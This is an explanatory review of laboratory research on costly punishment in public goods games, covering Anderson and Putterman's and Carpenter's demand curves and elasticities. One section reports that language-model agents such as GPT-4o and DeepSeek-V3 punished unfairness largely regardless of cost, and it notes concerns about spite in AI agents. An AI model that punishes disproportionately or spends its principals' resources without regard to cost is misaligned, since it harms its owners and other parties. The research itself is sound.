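# The price of costly punishment: how much people and AI agents cut back when sanctioning gets dearer

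## What punishment costs and how a demand curve is drawn from it

In experimental economics, costly punishment means giving up some of one's own money to reduce someone else's, usually that of a person who has behaved unfairly. Carpenter (2006), in *The demand for punishment*, traces the first laboratory evidence to bargaining games of the early 1980s, in which people rejected a small share of a sum, and so got nothing, to spite the person who had offered it. Many later experiments found the same willingness to punish in groups. To measure how much this willingness depends on the cost, researchers change the price of punishing and record how much punishment people buy at each price. More recently, they have run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

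### One round of the game

Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping money that would benefit the group more if contributed. In Carpenter's version, four players each receive 25 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays half a token to each of the four, whoever contributed it, so a contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 2 to the group as a whole. Each player ends with 50 tokens if all four contribute everything and 25 if nobody contributes.

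If three players contribute all 25 of their tokens and the fourth, the free rider, contributes nothing, the project holds 75 tokens and pays 37.5 to each player. The contributors end with 37.5, while the free rider also keeps her own 25 and ends with 62.5. If she had contributed all her tokens too, each player would have ended with 50, so her choice gained her 12.5 and cost each of the others 12.5.

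In the punishment stage, the players learn what others contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. Say one contributor takes 10 tokens from the free rider at a cost of a quarter of a token each. The contributor pays 2.5 and ends with 35, and the free rider ends with 52.5. The 10 tokens go back to the experimenter, so the contributor is left 2.5 poorer. A player who cared only about his own money would never punish, and a free rider who expected such opponents would have nothing to fear. The standard economic prediction is therefore that adding a punishment stage changes nothing.

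Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested that prediction with students who received 20 tokens a period and changed groups at random. Average contributions were 3.7 tokens without a punishment stage and 11.5 with one. Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others.

### Price, quantity, money and harm

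The price of punishment is what the punisher pays to take one unit from the target, which is 0.25 in the example above. The impact is the amount the target loses, which is 10 tokens in that example. Some researchers report the inverse of the price. In *Group Cooperation Under Alternative Peer Punishment Technologies*, Casari and Luini (2005) let punishers spend one token to remove three from the target and call this a "fine-to-fee ratio" of 3, which is a price of one third.

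In Fehr and Gächter's game, the price of punishment varied. Players bought punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings, and the cost per point rose from one token for the first to five for the tenth. If three players in a group contributed all 20 tokens and one contributed none, the contributors earned 24 tokens each and the free rider earned 44. A first point, which cost one token, would then take 4.4 tokens from the free rider but only 2.4 from a contributor, so the price per token removed was about 0.23 for the free rider and 0.42 for a contributor. Free riders were both more annoying and cheaper to punish, and researchers cannot fully separate these two reasons for punishing them using the data. Later experimenters mostly charged a constant rate per unit removed, which lets them vary the price deliberately.

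With such a rate in place one can draw a demand curve for punishment: the quantity bought at each price, with the offence held fixed. Its steepness is usually given as a price elasticity, the percentage change in punishment bought when the price rises by one per cent. Demand is inelastic when that number lies between 0 and −1. Since spending is price times quantity, a small change in price gives, approximately,

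% change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × % change in price.

At an elasticity of −0.8, close to Carpenter's main estimate of −0.79, a 10 per cent price rise cuts punishment by about 8 per cent and raises spending on it by about 2 per cent. People can therefore punish less but spend more on punishment when its price rises. Spending falls only if the elasticity is below −1.

The price of punishment is harder to track when an experiment sells punishment points, because a researcher can raise it either by charging more per point or by reducing the penalty each point imposes. The numbers below are invented.

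| | Cost of a point | Target's loss per point | Price | Points bought | Money spent | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Points do half the harm | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Points cost twice as much | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Points do a quarter of the harm | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The price of punishment doubles in both middle rows of the table. In both, the punisher spends more money and hurts the target less, but he buys more points when each does half the harm and fewer when each costs twice as much. Someone counting points would therefore conclude that the higher price increased punishment in the first case and reduced it in the second. The target's loss falls in both cases, so it is the natural quantity to plot on the demand curve.

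Real data also show that people can buy less punishment while spending more on it. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman offered some participants prices between 0 and 30 cents for each dollar removed, and others prices between 30 and 70 cents. Those offered the higher prices removed far less on average (0.38 dollars against 1.88) but spent slightly more (0.17 dollars against 0.14).

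A person's cut-off price is the price at which he or she stops punishing altogether. Group averages can hide it. For example, four people might each remove 8 tokens from a free rider when the price is below their cut-off and none when it is above. Three have cut-offs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the fourth punishes at every price offered. The group average is then 8 tokens at a price of 0.25, 6 at 0.50, 4 at 0.75 and 2 at 1.00. The average falls steadily, although each person always removes either 8 tokens or none. For the fourth person, the experiment can establish only that the cut-off, if there is one, is above the highest price tried.

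### Anger, or a taste with a price

Anderson and Putterman describe two accounts of why people punish strangers for no gain. In the first, a cooperator who finds that somebody has exploited the group is so angry that he punishes "without pausing to weigh the consequences", which would make the demand curve flat. In the second, hurting a free rider gives satisfaction much as jam or ice cream does, and the punisher compares that satisfaction with the cost.

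Casari and Luini write the second idea as a formula. A punisher's satisfaction is his earnings from the contribution stage, minus the cost of the punishment, plus a term for the pleasure of punishing, which grows with each unit but by less each time. In an invented example, removing a first token from the free rider is worth 1.0 of the punisher's own tokens, a second 0.8, a third 0.6, a fourth 0.4 and a fifth 0.2. He buys each unit that is worth at least its price. He therefore removes four tokens at a price of 0.25, three at 0.50, one at 0.90 and none above 1.00, so his cut-off is just over 1.00. A worse offence raises all these values. If they double, he removes four tokens at 0.50 and stops only when the price passes 2.00.

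The two accounts make different predictions about price. If anger makes punishers ignore the cost, they take the same amount from the offender at every price they can afford, including zero. Elasticity is then zero, and spending rises in proportion to the price. If punishing is a taste, people punish less as the price rises, and many should have a price above which they stop. Both accounts predict harsher punishment for worse offenders, so evidence that punishment fits the offence does not help to choose between them.

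Fehr and Gächter attribute punishment of free riders to anger, but angry people can still take the cost of punishing into account. Casari and Luini conclude that punishment is an emotional reaction "unresponsive to changes in the strategic environment", but they varied whether group members punished all at once or in turn, seeing what others had already done to the target. The ratio stayed at three to one throughout, so their result concerns whether people hold back when someone else has already punished, and doesn't show how they respond to price. Even a flat demand curve wouldn't establish that people punish out of anger, because someone following a fixed rule such as "always punish an unequal split" would also produce one. Distinguishing the two takes further tests.

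### Keeping everything else still

A demand curve is readable only if nothing but the price moves along it. In a group game several other things tend to move.

The price of punishment can change the behaviour being punished. If players know that punishment is about to become expensive, they may free ride more, so free riding may be worst when the price is highest. The added provocation then offsets some of the price's effect on punishment, and the raw averages make people look less sensitive to price than they are. Carpenter announced his prices in advance, in blocks of three periods, and contributions did fall over time in the sessions where the price rose. He dealt with this by running half the sessions with falling prices and by controlling for contributions in the analysis. Anderson and Putterman designed their experiment to avoid the problem. Each participant faced five prices, one per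 round, in a random order, and saw the current price only after everybody had contributed. Nobody knew the prices others faced. A participant's price in a given round could therefore affect how much she punished but not how much anybody had contributed.

Even when prices are assigned at random, some free riders contribute less than others, because players choose their own contributions. Researchers therefore measure provocation, usually as the gap between the target's contribution and the average contribution of the rest of the group. They include it with the price in a regression, a formula fitted to all the decisions at once to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. This lets them compare how much players punish equally stingy targets at different prices.

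The experiment must also remove the prospect of future gain. Someone who will meet the free rider again may punish in the hope of better behaviour later, so the amount he spends is a poor measure of his taste for punishing. Fehr and Gächter compared groups that stayed together for ten periods with groups drawn afresh from 24 people each period, where the chance of meeting the same three people in the next period was below 0.05 per cent. As a check, they added a "perfect stranger" version in which no two people met more than once. Anderson and Putterman used perfect strangers throughout, with 18 people in a session, groups of three and five rounds.

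Under stranger matching, the punisher cannot benefit later, but Elster (2005) points out that third parties might, if the target behaves better in her next group. A public-spirited player could punish for that reason. Anderson and Putterman checked the last round, when no later group existed to benefit, and found that punishment was no different from earlier rounds once they allowed for price and contributions. Public spirit is therefore unlikely to explain most of the punishment they saw, though they could test this in only one round of five. Players might also hold back from punishing in the hope that another member will pay to do it. Carpenter prevented this by letting each player see and punish only one other member of the group.

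A limited budget can make a punisher look sensitive to price when he is not. Someone with 30 tokens who spends them all on punishment at any price removes 30 tokens from the target at a price of 1, 15 at a price of 2 and 10 at a price of 3. His elasticity is −1, but only because his budget limits him. Where a target's earnings cannot drop below zero, an avid punisher also soon reaches that floor at low prices, so measured demand at those prices is too low. The budget must therefore be large enough not to bind. In Carpenter's data it never did, since every participant had money left after punishing in every period, even though a contributor with 37.5 tokens could have removed only about 9 at his top price of 4.

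### What to do with the zeros

Most opportunities to punish go unused. Of the 1,080 decisions Carpenter recorded, 845 were to buy no punishment, as were 1,489 of the 2,160 in Anderson and Putterman's experiment. These zeros make the ordinary way of fitting a line through data unreliable, because they combine people who would have punished at a slightly lower price with people who would never have considered it. Nobody can buy a negative amount of punishment, so both are recorded as zero. Statisticians call such data censored.

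Suppose a person's inclination to punish, measured in tokens, is 3 at a price of 0.25, 1 at 0.50, −1 at 0.75 and −3 at 1.00, a drop of 2 with every step. Since she can't buy a negative amount of punishment, the experimenter observes 3, 1, 0 and 0. The zeros make the best straight line through these points only half as steep as her true inclination, so a reader might think she is half as sensitive to price as she is. Dropping the zeros doesn't fix this in real data, because the purchases that remain at high prices come from the people most inclined to punish.

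Researchers usually handle zero purchases with the tobit model. It assumes that each decision reflects an unobserved inclination to punish, which depends on price, provocation and chance. The recorded purchase equals this inclination when it is positive and is zero otherwise. To fit the model, researchers use the exact amount of each positive purchase, but for each zero they use only the probability that the inclination was zero or below. The analyses of both experiments also allowed each participant a different baseline, because several decisions by one person are not independent.

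A tobit coefficient describes the hidden inclination to punish, which can change a good deal in people far below zero without changing what they do. To get an elasticity of actual purchases, Carpenter combines the effect of a price change on whether people punish with its effect on how much those who punish anyway buy. Anderson and Putterman's coefficient implies that raising the price from 40 to 90 cents lowers the inclination by about 1.35 units, while the expected punishment of someone who contributed two dollars too little drops only from 0.40 units to 0.20. The model also has a weakness that matters particularly for punishment, because it treats people who refuse on principle as if a low enough price or a bad enough offence would make them punish.

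### Why ask this of AI agents

Companies use language models as agents to allocate money, screen applicants and deal with other parties on their behalf, and an agent that punishes without regard to cost spends its owner's resources. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu argue that evaluators should have AI systems play economic games, vary the payoffs and estimate the systems' preferences from their choices. In the games they describe, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely responded to the payoffs.

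Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists "punitiveness", a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, among the traits that could make advanced AI systems dangerous to one another and to people. She wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI causing suffering on a vast scale. She adds that researchers must distinguish punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence, which are desirable. The same group's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that spite could draw AI agents into conflicts that harm the agents themselves. In a game, spite should lead to a high cut-off price or none at all, among other things.

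*Outraged AI* (2025) concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) combined several degrees of unfairness with several punishment costs and found that DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate, largely regardless of what it had to pay. Newer models have since replaced both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

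## Anderson and Putterman: random prices among strangers

To judge whether an AI agent ignores the cost of punishing, we need to know how much people respond to that cost. Anderson and Putterman isolated the effect of price unusually well, because they drew each participant's price at random and revealed it only after everybody had contributed. The figures below come from their 2003 Brown University working paper. They revised the paper before it appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2006, so the published figures may differ.

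### Five rounds, five prices

The participants were 216 students in twelve sessions, nine at the University of Rhode Island and three at Brown. In each round they formed groups of three, and each person received ten experimental dollars, worth 25 US cents each. Every experimental dollar put in the group account paid 0.60 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.40 on it while the group received 1.80 in total. If two members contributed everything and the third nothing, the contributors ended up with 12 experimental dollars each and the free rider with 22.

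Each participant then saw what the other two had contributed, learned her own price, and chose how many dollars, if any, to remove from each of them. She could not remove more than a person had earned, or spend more than she had earned herself in the contribution stage. Participants read instructions about reducing earnings, with no mention of punishment. At the end of the round, they learned how much they had lost in total but not who had removed it, and then joined a group of people they had not played with before.

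Anderson and Putterman used three sets of five prices, and 72 people faced each set. The prices per dollar removed were 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 cents in the widest set, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 cents in the cheapest, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cents in the third. Participants knew the prices in their set but not the order. Each person faced every price once, with two possible targets each time, so each individual demand curve is based on ten decisions.

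### The curve

Contributions started at about 70 per cent of the endowment and fell only slightly over the five rounds, so most free riding was moderate. But 161 of the 216 participants punished someone at least once, 147 of them at a price above zero. The average amount each participant removed from each other group member's earnings fell steeply as the price rose.

| Price per dollar removed | Average dollars removed | Average spent | Price sets behind the figure |
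|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | over 3 | 0 cents | 0–120 and 0–30 |
| 5 cents | 1.95 | 10 cents | 0–30 |
| 10 cents | 1.62 | 16 cents | 0–30 |
| 60 cents | 0.49 | 29 cents | 0–120 and 30–70 |
| 120 cents | 0.38 | 46 cents | 0–120 |

The spending column is price times quantity. When the price rises 24-fold, from 5 to 120 cents, punishment falls to about a fifth of its initial level, so spending on it rises nearly fivefold.

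These numbers also give rough elasticities. When a price changes this much, the percentage depends on whether one measures from the lower or the higher price, so it is better to compare logarithms:

elasticity ≈ ln(Q₂ / Q₁) ÷ ln(P₂ / P₁),

where Q is the quantity bought and P the price. Between 5 and 10 cents this gives ln(1.62/1.95) ÷ ln(10/5), or −0.27. Between 10 and 60 cents it gives −0.67, and between 60 and 120 cents −0.37. Demand is inelastic throughout, though far from flat. No elasticity exists for the step from zero to 5 cents, because a rise from zero has no percentage.

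If anger had made the participants ignore the price, they would still have removed 1.95 dollars from each target when each dollar removed cost them 120 cents. Punishing both other group members this much would have cost 4.68 dollars, which they could have afforded, since they had earned about 15 dollars on average in the contribution stage. Anderson and Putterman also found no sign that a participant's earnings affected how much she punished.

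The elasticities need some caution, because only the step from 5 to 10 cents compares one group of participants with itself. The 60-cent average mixes people from two price sets, and those in the 30–70 set punished less than the others even at prices they shared, so the drop from 10 to 60 cents is probably steeper than it would be for a single group. The difference between sets may be due to chance, since a test on the two prices common to the 0–120 and 30–70 sets gave a p-value of 0.28, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 28% of the time if the sets did not really differ.

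The downward slope does not depend on pooling the price sets. Punishment fell at every step within the 0–120 and 0–30 sets, and it fell overall within the 30–70 set, though not between 50 and 60 cents. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, also found a downward slope, but in groups that stayed together.

Participants given the cheapest set of prices contributed a little more on average (6.76 dollars, against 6.31 in the 0–120 set and 6.34 in the 30–70 set), perhaps because they expected others to punish freely. But they finished with the least money, 11.36 dollars a round, against 12.44 and 13.97 in the other two sets, respectively. Each of them spent only about 28 cents a round on punishing and lost about 3.76 dollars to other people's punishment.

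### Separating price from provocation

Anderson and Putterman fitted a tobit model to all 2,160 decisions to hold the offence fixed, which the raw curve does not do. The model included the price, how many dollars the target's contribution fell below the average of the other two members, how many dollars it rose above that average, and an adjustment for rounds in which punishment was free.

In the fitted model, each extra cent of price lowers the inclination to punish by 0.027 units, and each dollar that a member's contribution falls below the average raises it by 0.532. An extra dollar of shortfall therefore offsets a price increase of about 20 cents. Both effects are highly statistically significant. Contributing more than the average brought no measurable further protection from punishment.

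Punishment followed the size of the offence quite closely. At a price of 10 cents, the model predicts one dollar of punishment for someone who fell 5.50 dollars short and half a dollar for someone who fell 2.70 dollars short.

Holding the offence fixed gives elasticities that are less affected by the pooling problem. For a target two dollars short of the average, expected punishment falls from 0.40 to 0.20 dollars as the price rises from 40 to 90 cents, an elasticity of −0.85, which is close to Carpenter's −0.79. For a target 5.20 dollars short, it falls from 1.00 to 0.50 dollars as the price rises from 5 to 60 cents, an elasticity of only −0.28.

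The elasticities of −0.85 and −0.28 differ largely because the model gives every extra cent the same effect on the inclination to punish. A 1 per cent price rise is a twentieth of a cent when the price is 5 cents but nearly a whole cent when it is 90, so quoting a single elasticity for this experiment is misleading. The punisher's expected spending rises with the price for both offences, from 16 to 18 cents for the smaller and from 5 to 30 cents for the larger.

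Fehr and Gächter's design could not separate the effect of price from the effect of free riding, because free riders were also cheaper to punish. Casari reanalyzed their data in *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments* and found a correlation of 0.66 between the target's shortfall in contributions and the amount each unit of the punisher's money removed from the target's earnings. Anderson and Putterman avoided the problem by setting a price per dollar removed that did not depend on the target.

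### When punishment is free

Standard economic theory makes no prediction about punishment at a price of zero, because someone who cares only about her own money is indifferent between removing nothing from another player and removing everything. Punishing took no extra effort either, since participants had to type a number anyway. If they did not care about one another's earnings, their entries should have formed no pattern.

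Participants punished in 161 of 288 opportunities (56 per cent) when it was free, compared with 510 of 1,872 (27 per cent) when it cost something. Anderson and Putterman modelled the free decisions separately and again found that people punished more the further the target fell short of the average. Expected punishment was 3.26 dollars for someone two dollars short and 4.58 dollars for someone four dollars short.

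Anderson and Putterman conclude that people generally do not punish a target who has not "earned" it, even at no cost. That seems too strong, because the same fitted formula gives an expected loss of about 2.2 dollars for a target who contributed exactly the average. The tobit model may exaggerate this loss, because it fits a smooth bell curve to decisions that were often zero and occasionally very large. Still, free riders lost more, and other people lost a fair amount as well.

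Participants also aimed free punishment about as well as costly punishment. Of all the punishments in the experiment, 23.1 per cent fell on the group's highest contributor or somebody tied for that position. The figure was 22.7 per cent for punishments that cost something, which implies about 24 per cent for free ones. People punishing at random in a group of three would hit a top contributor at least a third of the time, so participants aimed both kinds better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

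When punishment was free, members also removed more than was needed to equalize earnings. All members receive the same payment from the group account, so someone who contributes two dollars less than another member earns two dollars more. Removing 3.26 dollars from her leaves her with less than the person who punished her, even before the third member punishes anyone.

In the main model, expected punishment of an average contributor also jumps by about 0.78 dollars when the price reaches zero, and punishment of a free rider jumps by more. Fourteen participants punished only when it was free. A demand curve drawn through the zero-price point would therefore make people look more sensitive to small positive prices than they were.

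### Paying more than the target loses

At the other end of the range, the 72 people with the widest price set each had one round in which removing a dollar cost them $1.20. They used 23 of their 144 opportunities to punish at that price, and 14 people accounted for all 23. Each person could punish only the two others in their group, so nine of the 14 must have punished both.

The 23 purchases were more than token amounts by the standards of the experiment. The average over all 144 decisions was 0.381 experimental dollars, so each purchase averaged about 2.4 and cost the punisher about 2.90. That cost was roughly 72 US cents, out of average earnings of 20.61 US dollars for the session. The stakes were small, and a few purchases may have been mistakes, although all participants had worked through practice examples of the punishment stage.

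Purchases at this price bear on Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion, in which people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, earning more. In this theory, a contributor punishes a free rider to narrow the gap between them, which works only if the free rider loses more than the punisher pays. Suppose a member contributed 10 dollars and the target 4, which puts the target 6 dollars ahead. If the member removes 2 dollars at a price of 1.20, the member pays 2.40 and the gap grows to 6.40. If both contributed 10 dollars, they start level, and the same purchase puts the member 40 cents behind.

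In 17 of the 23 cases the target had contributed the same as the punisher or less, so buying punishment could only create or widen a gap between their earnings. In the other six the target had contributed more and was already behind. Punishment narrowed the gap slightly, because the punisher lost more than the target, but it left both of them poorer. A wish for equality seems an unlikely motive there too, because those six punishers were hurting someone who had been more generous than they were, which is antisocial punishment.

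Anderson and Putterman say the result partly violates the inequality-aversion theory, but that the theory may still be a useful approximation. The result also shows that 120 cents was above the cut-off price for 58 of the 72 people, at least for the targets they happened to face. The experiment found no cut-off price for the other 14, and its prices did not go high enough to show whether they had one.

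### Three types of participant

In a questionnaire after the last round, some participants said they punished anybody who contributed less than a certain amount, while others said they punished only when it was free. Still others said punishing was irrational because it could not benefit them, or that it was simply wrong.

Anderson and Putterman used a statistical method devised by the economists El-Gamal and Grether to see whether the decisions fell into similar groups. The method assumes that people belong to a fixed number of types, each with its own tobit coefficients. A computer tries many sets of coefficients, assigns each person to the type under which her ten decisions are most probable, and keeps the set that best fits everyone's decisions. Anderson and Putterman ran the search from 1,000 random starting points, because a single search can easily stop at coefficients that fit better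 than similar ones but aren't the best overall.

With two types allowed, the method split the sample into 69 per cent low punishers and 31 per cent high punishers. With three, it separated out people who almost never punish. The type names in the table are shorthand for these patterns.

| | Non-punishers | Responsive punishers | Aggressive punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 30.6% | 47.2% | 22.2% |
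| Opportunities on which they punished | 4% | 32% | 67% |
| Average dollars removed per opportunity | 0.24 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Effect of one extra cent of price on inclination | −0.483 | −0.054 | −0.016 |
| Effect of one dollar of shortfall on inclination | 0.565 (could be chance) | 0.859 | 0.012 (could be chance) |

Anderson and Putterman stopped at three types because the result made intuitive sense and a fourth would have taken too much computing. The method would also divide people into types if punitiveness varied continuously, so the percentages are better read as a description of how punitiveness varies than as a count of distinct kinds of people.

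The 66 non-punishers bought punishment only 26 times in 660 opportunities, and 11 people made all of those purchases. Six of the 11 punished only when it was free or cost 5 cents. The coefficient of −0.483, which suggests extreme sensitivity to price, rests on those few purchases. Many of the non-punishers had objected to punishment itself, so a lower price would presumably not have changed their minds.

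Responsive punishers ignored small shortfalls, punished serious free riding, and quickly cut back on punishment when its price rose. They also tended to punish people who contributed well above the average, though less than they punished free riders. Members facing them were therefore safest contributing about as much as everyone else.

The 48 aggressive punishers did about two fifths of the punishing in the experiment. At any price above zero, how much they punished did not detectably depend on how much the target had contributed. The margin of error excludes an effect larger than about 0.14 per dollar of shortfall, compared with 0.859 for the responsive punishers. Yet their purchases still fell as the price rose, and the decline is unlikely to be due to chance (the coefficient is −0.016, with a standard error of 0.004). When punishment was free, they took more from free riders than from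 other targets, a change that Anderson and Putterman do not explain.

The coefficients for the two punishing types imply quite different demand curves. Putting them through the tobit formula gives these expected purchases:

| Target's shortfall | Price | Responsive punishers | Aggressive punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 30 cents | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| 2 dollars | 120 cents | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 6 dollars | 30 cents | 2.04 | 1.88 |
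| 6 dollars | 120 cents | 0.37 | 0.98 |

At a price of 30 cents, a responsive punisher is predicted to take slightly more from a serious free rider than an aggressive punisher does. When the price rises to 120 cents, the responsive punisher cuts this punishment by about 80 per cent, so his spending on it falls from 61 to 45 cents, and he almost stops punishing the smaller offence. The aggressive punisher cuts back by about half for both offences, and his spending on the serious free rider doubles, from roughly 56 cents to 1.16 dollars. The predictions at 120 cents are less certain than those at 30 cents, because only a third of the participants ever saw a price above 70 cents.

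The price elasticity of punishment is about −1.2 for the larger offence and −1.7 for the smaller among responsive punishers, and about −0.5 for both among aggressive punishers. The inelastic demand in the pooled data is partly an average of people who spend less on punishment as its price rises and people who spend more. Aggressive punishers therefore account for a growing share of the remaining punishment at high prices, where what the target did matters least.

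## Carpenter: how much less is bought as the price rises, and by whom

In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, 14 of 72 people still punished at the highest price, 1.20. Carpenter's prices went up to 4, at which a player had to give up four tokens to take one from the target. He also compared how free riders and cooperators respond to price, and concluded that cooperators punish largely on principle, with little regard to cost. His data support that conclusion less well than his published elasticities suggest.

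### Fifteen periods, five prices

The participants were 72 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in six sessions. They played 15 periods of the public goods game in groups of four, which a computer reshuffled each period. The price of punishment was 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and each price lasted three periods. It rose in three sessions and fell in the other three. Each player saw one other group member's contribution and could punish only that person, who did not see hers.

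Players typed how many tokens to spend, and the target lost that number multiplied by a rate that changed every three periods. One token removed four from the target at the lowest price and a quarter of a token at the highest. A player who ignored the rate and typed the same number every time would therefore remove half as much whenever the price doubled, an elasticity of exactly −1. A player would show an elasticity near zero only by noticing the price and spending more as it rose, to keep the harm constant.

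The stakes were small. A token was worth four US cents, and the students earned 26.26 dollars on average, including five dollars for turning up. When they punished, they took away about 8.5 tokens, or 34 cents. Of the students, 32 per cent never punished.

If the sessions were equal in size, each had 12 people, and a player had a 3 in 11 chance of being grouped again in the next period with a given person she had just punished. That chance is much higher than in experiments with larger sessions or perfect-stranger matching, so a player had slightly more reason to hope that punishing someone would benefit her later.

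Small sessions also meant that players influenced one another, so their decisions are not independent evidence. Carpenter checked for this by comparing the first period, before players had met, with the later ones, and found no significant difference in what drove punishment. But he had to leave price out of the comparison because only two of the five prices occurred in the first period, so the check provides little evidence about whether the price estimate is sound.

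### From −1.22 to −0.79

Holding only the punisher's income constant, Carpenter estimated that a 1 per cent price rise reduced punishment by 1.22 per cent, so spending on punishment fell. He then also controlled for the punisher's sex, how far the punisher's and the target's contributions were from the group average, what the others had contributed in the previous period, and whether prices were rising. With these controls, a 1 per cent price rise reduced punishment by 0.79 per cent.

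The added variables also had sizeable effects. Targets received 0.13 tokens more punishment for each token they contributed below the group average, and 0.07 more for each token the punisher contributed above it. Contributions averaged about 7.5 tokens out of 25, so a target who contributed nothing to a typical group lost about one token more than one who contributed the average. Raising the price by one from its average would cancel that difference.

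Carpenter explains the smaller elasticity by saying that the simpler estimate counted some effects of free riding as effects of price. As punishment got more expensive, he argues, players bought less of it, so the threat of it weakened and people free rode more. In the sessions where the price rose, contributions fell steadily. Once most people contribute very little, nobody can fall far below the average and nobody stands far above it. The offences are then smaller, and the high contributors who punish most are gone, just when the price is highest. The extra free riding might also have provoked more punishment, but if that had been the main effect, the estimate would have grown when he added the controls.

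One can rebuild the −0.79 from the published coefficients. Carpenter used both the price and its square, which allows the demand curve to bend, and his estimates imply

change in punishment per unit of price = −1.93 + 2 × 0.32 × price.

At the average price of 1.55 this is −0.94 tokens. The average purchase, counting the zeros, was about 1.84 tokens, so

elasticity = −0.94 × 1.55 ÷ 1.84 = −0.79.

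The figure therefore describes prices around 1.55. The fitted curve also stops falling at a price of about 3 and then rises slightly. That rise should not be taken literally, because punishment stopped altogether at a price of 4 in the sessions where the price rose.

Carpenter's regression contains an extra term that makes the effect of price 0.32 tokens stronger in the rising sessions. The calculation reproduces his −0.79 only without that term, so the published figure seems to describe the falling sessions. Including the term gives −1.26 × 1.55 ÷ 1.84, or −1.06, for the rising ones. The difference could easily be chance, because the term's standard error is as large as the term. The average of the two figures is about −0.9.

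Carpenter concludes that demand is inelastic, but he gives no margin of error for the elasticity, and a value of −1 looks quite compatible with his data. Even an elasticity of −0.79 means that people respond considerably to price. If it held across a doubling of the price, they would buy 42 per cent less punishment and spend 16 per cent more on it.

Players knew the order of prices in advance, which may also have made them look more sensitive to price than they are. Those in the rising sessions knew that punishment would never be cheaper than at the start, so they may have punished more while it was cheap. Those in the falling sessions may have held back until the price dropped.

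Carpenter recognises that players might have timed their punishment to the price, and reports that the direction of price changes had no significant effect when he controlled for it. But anticipation would add punishment at low prices and remove it at high prices whether prices rose or fell, so comparing the two kinds of session cannot reveal it. Reshuffling the groups makes the problem smaller, because a player who waited for a lower price would probably have lost track of the person who had annoyed her. Anderson and Putterman also offer some reassurance, since they found a similar elasticity for a modest offence among participants who could not plan ahead.

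### Do richer players punish more?

Economists call a good ordinary if people buy less of it when its price rises, normal if they buy more of it when their income rises, and inferior if they buy less of it when their income rises. Carpenter describes punishment as an ordinary good in the abstracts of both his 2002 working paper and the published version, but he calls it normal in the first and inferior in the second.

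The label is so unstable because the published estimates change when controls are added. Without controls, a 1 per cent rise in income goes with a statistically significant 0.27 per cent fall in punishment. With controls, the fall shrinks to 0.09 per cent and could easily be zero. Somebody with 100 more tokens to spend would buy about 0.07 tokens less punishment, with a margin of error from roughly 0.27 less to 0.13 more.

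A player gained half a token by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so the players with the most money tended to have contributed least. Carpenter reports a correlation of 0.75 between a punisher's income and the distance of her contribution from the group average. Low contributors also punished less, so high income appeared to discourage punishment until he accounted for contributions.

Calling punishment a "normal" or an "inferior" good is therefore not justified. The safest reading is that small differences in money earned during a laboratory session hardly affect punishment. The effect of large differences in wealth remains an open question.

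Income could also matter indirectly. Players who punished spent an average of 14 per cent of their income in a period on it, so they might buy less punishment when its price rises because they can afford less of everything. Carpenter separated this effect from that of punishment becoming dearer relative to keeping the money, and attributed more than 99 per cent of the response to the change in relative price.

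### Principled cooperators and hypocritical free riders

Carpenter then classed players who contributed less than average over the 15 periods as free riders and the others as cooperators. He also estimated how each player's punishment varied with the target's contribution, to see whether that player punished free riders, cooperators or nobody. He found no cooperators who punished other cooperators.

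Carpenter puts 12 free riders and 11 cooperators in types that he says never punished. His counts do not quite add up, because they leave 16 purchases that none of the punishing types made. The other 49 players fall into the types below, which keep his names. The purchases exclude those from the first period, which he dropped because his analysis uses contributions from the previous period.

| Type | Whom they punished | Players | Purchases | Published price elasticity |
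|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principled cooperators | Free riders | 22 | 97 of 308 | −0.34 |
| Hypocritical free riders | Other free riders | 23 | 88 of 322 | −1.03 |
| Principled free riders | Cooperators | 4 | 12 of 56 | −0.03 |

The hypocritical free riders punished less as the price rose, and the effect is highly significant. Neither of the principled types showed a statistically significant response. Carpenter takes this to mean that the hypocrites abandon their morals when punishing gets expensive, while the principled types follow a norm whatever the price. The principled cooperators' norm helps the group, but he suggests that the principled free riders' norm may be a way of telling generous players that they are being foolish.

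The figure for the principled free riders is almost uninformative. It rests on 12 purchases by four people, and no variable in the regression predicted what they did, not even how much the target had contributed. Carpenter suggests the small number of observations as one explanation. A group that punished the wrong people whatever the price would be interesting, but these data cannot establish that one exists.

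The cooperators are a better test, since there were 22 of them and they bought more punishment than any other type. Carpenter also found that punishment in one period had no detectable effect on the target's contribution in the next, yet players went on punishing. He argues that they must have seen that it deterred nobody, and that they therefore punished for its own sake.

The players probably could not have seen this, because each saw only one other player's contribution per period, in a group that kept changing. And a player who punishes for its own sake may still care what it costs, as people do with most pleasures.

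*Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) provides some independent evidence that cooperators and defectors differ. When punishment could no longer change the gap in earnings between punisher and target, defectors stopped their spiteful punishment of cooperators, while cooperators spent even more on punishment than before. Losing this benefit of punishing evidently did not put cooperators off.

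### Do cooperators really ignore the price?

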